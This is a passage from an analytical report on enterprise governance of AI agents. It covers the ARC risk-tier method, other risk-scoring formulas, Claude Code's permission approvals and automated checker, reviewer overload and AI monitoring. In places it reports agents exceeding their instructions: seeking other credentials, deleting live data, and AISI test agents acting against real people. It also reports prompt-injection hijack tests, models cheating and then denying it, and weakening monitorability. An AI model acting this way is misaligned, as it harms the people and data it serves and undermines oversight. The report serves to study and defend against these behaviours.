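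They also examined 22 tools for running agents and found none that fully monitored how agents affect one another. All 35 company deployments they scored landed in the lowest band of their maturity scale. Those scores may overstate the problem, because they worked from public documents, in which few companies describe their security in detail, and counted missing evidence as a missing control. The lessons they draw from their own systems are probably the most useful part of the paper, though they don't name the companies or give failure rates. None of the three studies compares companies that use the CASE design with companies that don't.

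### Central control and local freedom

One argument for central control, made in Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders*, is that a rule built into the platform applies to every agent every time, whereas a written policy applies only when somebody remembers to check it. Central control also lets an organisation switch off an agent at night without first finding out which department owns it.

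However, a central team knows less about the work than the people who do it. It can see that the contract agent changed forty delivery dates yesterday, but a buyer would notice that one of the suppliers is closed in August. The review an agent needs also depends on local law. Microsoft's agent for HR and IT questions needed extra review by European works councils, which represent employees, because it could access personal information.

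Full reviews can also cause long delays. Suppose 30 agents a week need a full review and the reviewers can handle 20. After half a year, 260 agents are waiting, and a new request takes 13 weeks to reach the front of the queue. An employee who could build a working agent in an afternoon may not wait that long. If the employee uses a private account instead, the strict review has made the company less safe, because it loses the register entry, the logs and the permission limits.

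This objection is plausible, but sound survey evidence for it is hard to find. Microsoft warns that too many restrictions stifle useful ideas and states in its slides that employees want IT "out of the way", but it gives no data for either claim. Telukunta and colleagues cite industry surveys in which only about one in five companies had mature governance for agents. That figure describes the companies' policies and doesn't show why employees go around them. Some employees would probably use unapproved agents even if the review took only a day, because they don't know the rules or already like a particular tool.

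A large company could investigate this itself. It already knows how long each department waits for reviews, and a scan of its computers would show roughly how many unapproved agents each department runs. If the departments with the longest waits also run the most unapproved agents, faster reviews are worth trying, ideally in a few departments first. Employees would also be more willing to report such agents if the company offered to review and register them instead of deleting them.

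Telukunta and colleagues recommend that each department supervise its own agents within limits the company sets for everyone. The purchasing department would decide what its contract agent does and check the results, while the central team would run the gateway, the register and the credentials. This seems the best arrangement for agents that can do little harm, provided the department has somebody with the time and skill to supervise them. It is less suitable for an agent that can change trial records or pay suppliers, because the department that benefits from the agent shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is safe.

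## Scoring an agent's potential harm: the ARC method

A central team and a department can share the supervision of an agent only if they agree on how dangerous it is. MSD's levels of agency and Dayos's three questions are in-house methods for deciding this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a method, developed at the Responsible AI Institute, that any organisation can apply to the agents it builds. An assessor scores the agent on twelve dimensions, and the scores place it in one of three control tiers. (Singapore's government technology agency has a different framework with the same initials, by Khoo, Foo and Lee.)

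### Twelve scores and three tiers

Each dimension gets 1, 2 or 3 points. The table describes the lowest and highest scores and gives results for two of the sample agents that Liu and colleagues scored.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 3 | Decision-support system | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No live oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | The whole organisation | 2 | 1 |
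| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Full authority to carry out transactions | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole organisation or the public | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
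| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 | 1 |
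| **Total** | | | 17 | 15 |
| **Average** | | | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| **Tier** | | | 3 | 2 |

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The levels describe the role left to the user. The paper illustrates them with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
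|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or before a consequential action |
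| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The scores and the autonomy level determine the tier:

- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 also lifts an agent to this tier if it is on the borderline between low and medium.
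- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

ARC's recommended controls for Tier 1 are documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds controls such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the agent before anyone uses it.

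The decision-support system in the first table could be one that advises doctors or loan officers. It takes no action itself, and its average score of 1.42 (17/12) is below the threshold of 1.5. But some of these systems use medical or financial records, so it scores 3 for data sensitivity, which puts it in Tier 3. The transaction agent has three scores of 2 and none of 3, so it is in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, meant to keep an average from hiding one serious risk.

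### The highest score decides

The average appears in the rules but has almost no effect. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, so the requirement that it be below 1.5 adds nothing. An average of 1.5 or more needs at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score has already put the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The average could matter only in the borderline clause, and Liu and colleagues don't define "borderline". The autonomy level rarely matters either, because a level 5 agent should already score 3 on the autonomy dimension. For nearly every agent, the whole method reduces to one line:

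tier = highest of the twelve scores

With three possible scores on twelve dimensions, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible results. Only one is low risk, 4,095 are medium, and the other 99 percent are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven sample agents is in Tier 1 either. Four are in Tier 3 and three are in Tier 2. One of the Tier 2 agents is an autocomplete tool that suggests code and can't change a file. Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be in Tier 1, but it is in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and sees confidential source code, and hardly any useful office agent could avoid both session memory and confidential information.

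A rule based on the worst score can also hide improvements. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored the security controls of five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3 and worked out how feasible 54 kinds of attack were. When they let the weakest relevant control decide the rating, all five projects got the worst possible one, even after the researchers raised some control scores to the maximum. When they let certain controls compensate for others, the ratings differed between projects and improved with the higher scores. ARC has the same problem. If a hospital restricts its decision-support system to one user instead of a department, the system is safer but stays in Tier 3 as long as it reads medical records.

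The highest score is also sensitive to mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and hope that detailed descriptions will help. In the security study, two assessors using the same rubric agreed exactly on 60 percent of their scores and were within one level of each other on 97 percent. A difference of one level barely moves an average, but it can change an ARC tier. Suppose an assessor wrongly gives a 3 on one dimension in twenty. The chance of at least one wrong 3 among twelve dimensions is:

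1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Nearly half the agents that belong in Tier 2 would end up in Tier 3.

### A payment agent with no authority to pay

Scoring an agent too low is more dangerous than scoring it too high, and several of the sample transaction agent's scores seem too low. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to carry out financial or commercial actions, and their rubric gives full transaction authority a 3. But the sample agent scores 1 for action authority, as if it could only read or advise. It also scores 1 for reversibility, although payments are often hard to recover, and 2 for persistence, although it keeps account history across sessions.

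Correcting action authority alone would raise the total to 17, the same as the decision-support system's, and move the agent to Tier 3. Under the published scores, an agent that spends money gets lighter controls than a system that gives advice. Liu and colleagues may have had in mind an agent that prepares purchases for a person to complete. They add that Tier 2 is arguably the minimum for any transaction agent that deals with customers, and that extra features could easily raise the tier. A separate checklist covers whether the agent processes financial transactions, but the answer affects only the recommended controls, not the tier.

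Even a careful assessor can score only the access they know about. An assessor who didn't know about the stray token at PocketOS would probably have given its coding agent a low score for blast radius.

### Thirty agents in the same tier

ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its highest-rated member. This makes sense because a high-risk agent can spread its effects to the rest, but the rule ignores the number of agents and their combined reach. Suppose a company has 30 departments, and each uses an agent to plan its staff's shifts. Each agent can disrupt one department, so it scores 2 for blast radius and belongs in Tier 2. If all 30 run on the same model and a bad update makes them fail together, the whole company loses its shift plans. A single agent that could cause this would score 3 for blast radius, but the group stays in Tier 2. ARC would account for the danger if one agent directed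 the other 29, because directing a fleet scores 3 for control authority.

The company could fix this by scoring the group as if it were a single agent. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) do something similar when they assess a system's capability in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil. One of their systems uses separate agents to find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the causes and run repairs. Together the agents can pursue the whole goal of finding and fixing missing data, so Zheng and colleagues rate the system one level above its parts.

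A map of which agents rely on each other would also help, because it shows which agents to stop after a failure, and a shared tier doesn't. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution, with a rule to block only the agents that used a failed agent's output, directly or through other agents. When the agent that executes trades failed, the system therefore blocked six agents and left the other ten running. Liu and colleagues plan to extend ARC to multi-agent systems.

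### The case for strictness

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that ARC is too restrictive and might discourage tools such as ambient voice technology. They credit this technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, with making clinical work much more efficient. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards. They also expect products built without regard to governance to fail once the rules become binding.

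The argument against averaging scores is persuasive, because a payroll file is just as sensitive when the agent that reads it has no memory and works alone. But it doesn't follow that every agent with a single 3 needs the same controls. If an insurer with 3,000 agents had the same mix of tiers as the seven samples, about 1,700 of its agents would be in Tier 3. A board that tried to consider them all would soon be approving agents without reading about them.

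A company can keep the highest-score rule and choose controls for the dimension that set the tier. The decision-support system mainly needs limits on which records it can open and who can see its answers, while a payment agent needs a spending cap. Saxena writes in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* that the ARC assessment report lists the dimensions that drove the tier, so the company already has the information it needs to choose these controls.

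There is no evidence yet that ARC's tiers match actual harm. The sample scores only illustrate typical agents. Liu and colleagues don't report whether independent assessors put the same agent in the same tier, or whether Tier 3 agents cause more damage than Tier 2 agents.

### Autonomy or scope of harm

ARC puts every level 5 agent in Tier 3, even if it can't do much. Suppose a fruit importer has an agent that reads public weather reports overnight, unsupervised, and writes a morning summary. It has no private data to leak and can't change anything outside its own folder. A second agent pays the importer's suppliers, but a person approves every payment. ARC puts both in Tier 3, the weather agent for its autonomy and the payment agent for its action authority, so they get the same class of controls. If the importer gave the payment agent the same scores as the sample transaction agent, it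 would even rank below the weather agent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine autonomy with impact:

risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool score depends on how many tools the agent has and how much harm they can do, up to a maximum of 20. With one tool each, the weather agent scores 3.4 (0.6 × 1 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and the payment agent scores 8 (0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 5). Both are in the lowest of the three tiers, which includes every score under 15.2. An agent that needs approval for every action always falls in this tier, because its maximum score is 14. An agent that could empty the importer's bank account would therefore get the lightest controls because one person is expected to check each action carefully.

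The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies four factors: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its permissions and its blast radius. If each factor ran from 1 to 4, the weather agent would score 4 and the payment agent perhaps 36 (3 × 1 × 3 × 4), which ranks them correctly. But the payment agent would score 144 at full autonomy. Requiring a person's approval therefore cuts its score by three quarters, even if that person doesn't read the requests.

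Feng and colleagues designed their levels to describe autonomy, not to measure harm. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's tools. Their examples include an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. They also observe that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user only has to click "approve", and ask how designers can stop users from approving everything without thinking.

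At ExxonMobil, the risk assessment determines how much autonomy a system is allowed. Assessors first decide what the system is capable of, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then ask whether the risk would be acceptable at that level. If it wouldn't, they go down a level and ask again, and if even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

This process limited both of the company's example systems to one level below their capability. The system that repairs drilling data could pursue its goal without step-by-step supervision, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only give advice, because installing badly sized equipment in a well can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates for either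 system, and they rely on the company's existing questionnaire to determine how much risk is acceptable.

Their order of decisions is still better than ARC's. The scope of harm should determine how strict the controls are, and autonomy should determine which controls can work. No one is available to approve the weather agent's actions at night, but it needs little more than a cap on its computing bill and someone to check the forecast before placing a large order based on it. The payment agent needs a spending cap that holds even when its approver is distracted. Autonomy does affect how far damage spreads, because an unsupervised agent can repeat a mistake all weekend, so a highly autonomous agent that can move money needs a limit on its total payments as well as on each one.

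### Scoring once or scoring every action

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ARC score describes an agent only at the time it is scored. Saxena, one of ARC's three creators, draws on conversations with banks and payment networks to describe how an agent can change afterwards. Some payment agents began by flagging anomalies for a person to act on. Because they were reliable, their owners relaxed the confirmation requirements, then raised the autonomy thresholds and connected new systems. Saxena writes that no single change was a bad decision, but the company eventually had a high-risk agent that no one had decided to create, still under the controls of a cautious pilot project.

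Saxena therefore wants an agent reclassified whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially. A large company could trigger this automatically from its agent register. Updates by an outside vendor are harder to catch, because the vendor may change a model without telling the company. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams* says the institute is also developing a tool for continuous measurement, to use alongside ARC.

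Another approach is to score each action as it arises. The earlier *AURA* framework (2025) rates an action together with its context. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, weights actions by irreversibility: 0 for reading, 0.10 for changing a file with a saved history, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. Deployers can change these defaults if, for example, they have good backups.

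An action can't be scored from the tool's name alone. According to *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), the same tool can belong in different tiers depending on whether it reads a few records or exports all of them. The score also depends on the surrounding software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

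Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a working system, Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner, on a platform for companies that run chains of branches. A language model examines each new task and estimates its risk from four numbers between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × number of objects affected + 0.25 × crosses a boundary + 0.15 × recent failure rate

Severity is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change and 0.7 for a batch of changes. The third number is 1 if the task involves more than one brand or location. The system then chooses one of three tiers:

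- Light: a worker model plans the task and sends its actions to a gateway, which carries them out.
- Standard: a critic model reviews the plan first and can reject it.
- Full: a verifier model also checks the result, and a recovery model tries to repair any failure.

If the worker tries to change data during a Light task, the system moves the task to a higher tier, and the worker can't move it back. The gateway checks permissions in every tier and waits for a person to confirm any action it rates as medium or high risk.

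Pan and Hou tested the system on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks:

| Set-up | Tasks completed successfully | Unreviewed high-risk errors | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier chosen for each task | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |
| Full tier for every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| Tiers without the critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
| One agent without controls | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |

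Choosing a tier for each task cost less than half as much as full review and took about half the time. It also led to slightly more completed tasks, which Pan and Hou attribute to fewer time-outs and fewer needless interruptions. The critic seems to have done the most to prevent errors. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 percent is not meaningful, since each is about three tasks out of 537.

These results come from the system's own developers, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The error rates for the three tiers, weighted by their share of tasks, average about 0.75 percent instead of 0.5. The meaning of an "unreviewed" error is also unclear. The agent without controls had no reviewer for the roughly 60 percent of tasks that changed data or crossed a boundary, yet its rate is only 12.8 percent.

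The tiers don't seem to follow the published rule, so the working system presumably uses a different one. Under the published rule, every task that changes data starts in Standard, not in Light or Full. But 55 percent of tasks ran in Light, and only 40 percent were queries. If both figures describe the same tasks, about one in seven tasks changed data without a critic's review. Light also had the highest error rate, at 1.2 percent. The figures for Full don't fit the rule either, because 15 percent of tasks ran there but only 8 percent moved up a tier after starting.

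The formula also leaves out the value of what the agent changes. Deleting a company's only customer database affects one object and may cross no boundary. Even with the maximum severity of 1 and a high failure rate, its risk score would be only about 0.5, below the 0.6 threshold for Full. The method also relies on a language model to detect the risk, and Pan and Hou say that about 3.4 percent of tasks start in the wrong tier.

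Scoring each action therefore can't replace fixed limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends absolute rules for anything non-negotiable, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. The risk score then determines whether an action the rules allow needs approval or extra logging. An ARC assessment before launch can help a company choose those limits, because someone has to ask what data the agent can see and which systems it can change.

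How often a company should score its agents depends partly on its size. A firm with five agents has 60 ARC scores to fill in, twelve for each agent. That takes an afternoon, and the firm can repeat it whenever it connects an agent to something new. It probably can't build a system like Pan and Hou's, but it can set a payment limit at its bank. Microsoft has more than 500,000 apps and agents, so it would need over six million scores, and many would be out of date before anyone finished. Software can look up the information for some scores, such as which systems an agent can reach. People would still have to judge how much harm a wrong decision could do. They could start with the agents that have access to money, live databases or private records.

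## Human approval and automated checks: Claude Code

A control tier can require a person's approval for an action, but this gives no protection if the person accepts requests without reading them. The best data on how people approve actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code waits for the developer's permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic has studied how developers answer these requests, but it also built the automated checker that now answers most of them, so it has an interest in showing that people review them poorly.

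### How developers answer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that developers accept 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97 percent. Neither article gives a sample size.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still accepts 99 percent of requests. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of these users presumably want a different design, but they must be reading the plans.

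Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

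Human review added very little to the checker. Testers refused only 6 commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. But the testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own customer database is at stake probably reads more carefully, and Anthropic didn't measure how much more.

### Habits change with experience

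Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code sessions, and the other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who run Claude in their own agents. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do so by watching it and stepping in instead of approving each step.

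That seems right for the quality of the work, but it is weak evidence about safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17 percent). Seeing a dangerous action coming was not among the common reasons listed. Users also have to interrupt in time, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

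Many developers no longer approve commands at all. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company whose policy depends on developers approving each command should check the developers' settings, because they may have stopped doing so months ago.

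Only 0.8 percent of the sampled tool calls, or about 8,000 of 998,481, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. About 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way, but the true share is probably lower because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The 0.8 percent figure also reflects the makeup of the sample, in which nearly half the calls came from software engineering and agents that take many small steps count for more. A company whose agents mostly send emails or payments would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

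### How the checker decides

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the checker, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor on nearly every plan. A company that relied on the old default for human approval may therefore have lost that approval through a software update. Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

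In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The user's or the company's own rules can allow the action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow almost every command.
2. If no rule applies, Claude can usually read files and edit those in the project folder, since a developer can review the edits later.
3. The checker, a second model, judges nearly everything else before it happens.

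The checker sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If this flags the action, the checker reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second judgement is final.

Both judgements depend on what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. By default, the checker blocks actions such as mass deletion, releases to live systems and sending sensitive data outside the company. A request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project) doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies that colleagues share. Anthropic also designed the checker to stop an agent that hits a login error and starts looking for other credentials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. In one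 case at Anthropic, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data, and the checker stopped the agent from granting full control of the cloud account.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. If nobody is available, the blocked action doesn't run.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the checker will enforce it. But the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit needed such a rule.

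### Errors in 10,000 actions

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions. It wrongly allowed 17 percent of the 52 dangerous cases and 5.7 percent of the artificial leaks.

These percentages have different bases, so turning them into counts requires a guess about how many actions are dangerous. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 are:

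wrongly blocked = 9,900 harmless actions × 0.4% ≈ 40

wrongly allowed = 100 dangerous actions × 17% = 17

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only, 100 dangerous | 842 | 7 |
| Both judgements, 100 dangerous | 40 | 17 |
| Both judgements, 10 dangerous | 40 | 2 |

The second judgement spares users about 800 needless blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions. This is probably a good trade for a developer editing a website, but a hospital might rather accept the needless blocks. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, the checker stops 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six are false alarms. A person who sees mostly false alarms may start overriding them.

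The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Tests by outsiders have produced worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Across 253 actions, auto mode wrongly allowed 81 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. Error rates are probably lower in ordinary work, which contains fewer ambiguous requests, but vague instructions are still common in offices.

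A checker also can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. The same clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a sealed environment, then judges its effects and undoes them if it blocks the command. Harm occurred in 6.7 percent of 682 test tasks, compared with at least 14.8 percent under each of six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with another company's model as the checker, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's version. Trial runs work well for changes to files but badly for emails and payments, which can't be taken back.

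Anthropic's evidence from real use covers sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something about as serious as deleting live data without an explicit request from the user, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have kept manual approval, so the checker may account for only part of the difference.

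### When requests outrun reviewers

The testers had to read only one request at a time. An organisation with many agents can also reach oversight saturation, and Reid and colleagues describe how scrutiny then weakens. Reviewers come to trust the agent and stop forming their own view, repeated requests tire them, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. This can go unnoticed for a long time because careless approval looks the same as careful approval until a dangerous request arrives.

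Suppose each agent takes 200 actions a day and requests approval for 40 of them. A proper review takes two minutes, and a reviewer can concentrate on reviewing for five hours a day, which is enough for 150 requests:

reviewers needed = agents × requests per agent ÷ 150

| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 3 | 27 | 267 |
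| Share that two reviewers can examine properly | 75% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Time per request if two reviewers answer them all | 90 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Irreversible actions a day, at 0.8% | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Reviewers needed for irreversible actions only | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Two reviewers are a little rushed with ten agents and can barely read the requests with a hundred. The estimate of 150 a day may also be too high, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very little after 50.

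Requiring approval only for irreversible actions cuts the review work by a factor of 25. Reid and colleagues would also have people review anything that has a high impact or leaves the organisation, and cases that are new or that the system is unsure about. Limiting approval to irreversible actions is the most effective remedy, but the organisation has to sort the actions correctly, because no reviewer will see a dangerous action that someone has classed as reversible. The work also still grows with the number of agents, and at 1,000 agents the irreversible actions alone need eleven reviewers.

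Reid and colleagues therefore want a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A company with two reviewers and 100 agents could let requests wait until the next morning. Managers will dislike the delay because they bought the agents for speed, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible. If requests never wait, reviewers keep up by reading less of each one.

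To find out whether reviewers are still reading requests, an organisation can plant errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this safely, because approving the planted command had no effect. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, so a small firm should combine several months of results. The planted errors should also resemble the mistakes agents really make, because if reviewers learn to spot the fakes by their style, the score will rise while real errors still get through.

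Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, cancel its access, reverse its recent actions or return it to manual mode. Without it, a reviewer who refuses one bad payment can only wait for the agent to propose the next. This authority must cover the agent's other work, since an agent that has misunderstood one invoice has probably misunderstood similar ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that people keep the skill they need to judge the agent's decisions.

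### How far to trust the model and the monitor

The model's own behaviour is also a safeguard, because an agent that stays within its task needs less checking. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 19 percent of attacks succeeded when it had full access, and 5.8 percent when an automated reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

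Relying on an agent to behave well is less dependable than using technical blocks to limit what it can do. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test of four coding agents, in which agents crossed a set boundary in 4 of 60 runs without a technical block. That failure rate is acceptable for an agent that can only spoil a draft, but far too high for one that can delete customer records.

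A model can also limit itself by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask the user a question over twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the simplest, and that it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. However, auto mode encourages it to keep working instead of asking, so a company that switches on the checker may weaken this safeguard.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried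 to cheat and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked, which is another reason for auditors to look at the system itself.

During a cyber security test, some of AISI's own agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. Combining monitoring with stricter limits is sensible if monitors are becoming less reliable.

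A checker's error rate may also become outdated when the agent gets a new model. Vendors rarely have a reason to publish bad results. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) argue that independent evaluators should work inside AI developers and test the developers' claims about monitors. Most deployers couldn't arrange that, but they can ask a vendor for outside test results and retest the checker with a few planted errors after each model update.

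### A person for each decision or an audit afterwards

Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its experiment supports this for routine commands, where the checker caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The checker also isn't subject to fatigue, and it frees developers to do other things. At business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes, although this may be because keener developers switched first.

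A person can still know things that a checker doesn't, for example that the customer who is about to receive a final demand paid by phone this morning. People also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a checker that misjudges one kind of request may misjudge it for all 1,000 agents on the same day. The experiment compared the checker with testers clicking through a long series of prompts, not with a specialist who sees five requests a day, has ten minutes for each and knows what the system is for. The results are therefore a good reason to drop routine approvals but a much weaker one to drop the rare, important ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

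Auditing actions afterwards works for reversible ones, as with Dayos's routine tickets, but it matters which actions are audited. In the example with 100 dangerous actions, the checker allows 9,877 actions, of which 17 are dangerous. A random sample of 200 allowed actions has only about a 29 percent chance of including at least one of the 17. About ten of the 17 are among the roughly 800 actions that the checker first flagged and then cleared. If the logs show both judgements, an auditor who reads 150 actions a day could review all 800 in a little over five days.

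A small company with two developers and no dedicated reviewer will usually be safer with the checker than with approval requests that nobody reads, provided it also has a backup the agent can't reach and fixed rules that require a person to approve payments, deletions and releases. Those rules should produce only a few requests a day. A company with 1,000 agents can afford full-time reviewers and regular tests of their attention, but it also has far more dangerous actions for a checker to miss. If one missed action could stop the business, the company has to remove the agents' permission to take it, because a checker that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and a tired reviewer are both too unreliable.

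## Errors that spread between agents: the AI Village contact list

A checker that judges one action at a time can approve an action that is harmless on its own but causes trouble once other agents rely on it. Few actions are safer than creating an empty file, but in mid-2025 an empty file helped waste more than eight hours of work by each of four agents.

### A list that never existed

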